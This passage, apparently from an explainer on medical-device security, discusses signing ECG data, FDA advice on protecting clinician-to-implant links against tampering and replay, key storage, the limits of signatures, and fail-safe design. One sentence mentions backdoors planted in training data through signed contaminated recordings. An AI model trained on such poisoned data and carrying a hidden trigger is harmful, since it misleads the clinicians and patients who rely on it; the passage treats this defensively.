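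Legitimate processing, such as filtering and rescaling, also breaks the signature because it changes the samples. So each program that alters the recording must check the signature on its input and sign its output. If one program skips this, an attacker can make changes at that point.

Live links need similar protection. The FDA recommends that devices provide a way to verify the data they send, and considers this especially important for the link between a clinician's equipment and a pacemaker, defibrillator or neurostimulator. A cyclic redundancy check, which catches transmission errors, is not enough, because an attacker can compute a new one to match the altered data. The link also needs protection against replay, such as a number that the device uses only once, because an attacker could otherwise resend an earlier normal ECG with its valid signature.

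Cryptographic protections depend on keeping the keys secret. The FDA advises against storing a master key on devices or using serial numbers as keys, because one compromised device could then reveal the keys of others. Implants are harder to protect because their limited power, memory and computing capacity can restrict the choice of security algorithms, as Chase and colleagues note.

A valid signature shows that the data haven't changed since the device signed them, but not that the electrodes were on the right person or picked up only that person's signal. False signals injected by radio would still get a valid signature, and so would an ECG that a pilot's healthy friend recorded on the pilot's watch. Detecting these requires other evidence, such as readings from a second sensor. Signatures on training data can help trace a backdoor to the person who contributed it, but they can't stop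 that person from signing contaminated recordings.

The designer also has to decide what happens when a check fails. A wheelchair needs a safe way to stop and a manual control, in case someone corrupts the link. An implanted defibrillator has to keep working from its own electrodes even when it can't verify anything that arrives by radio.
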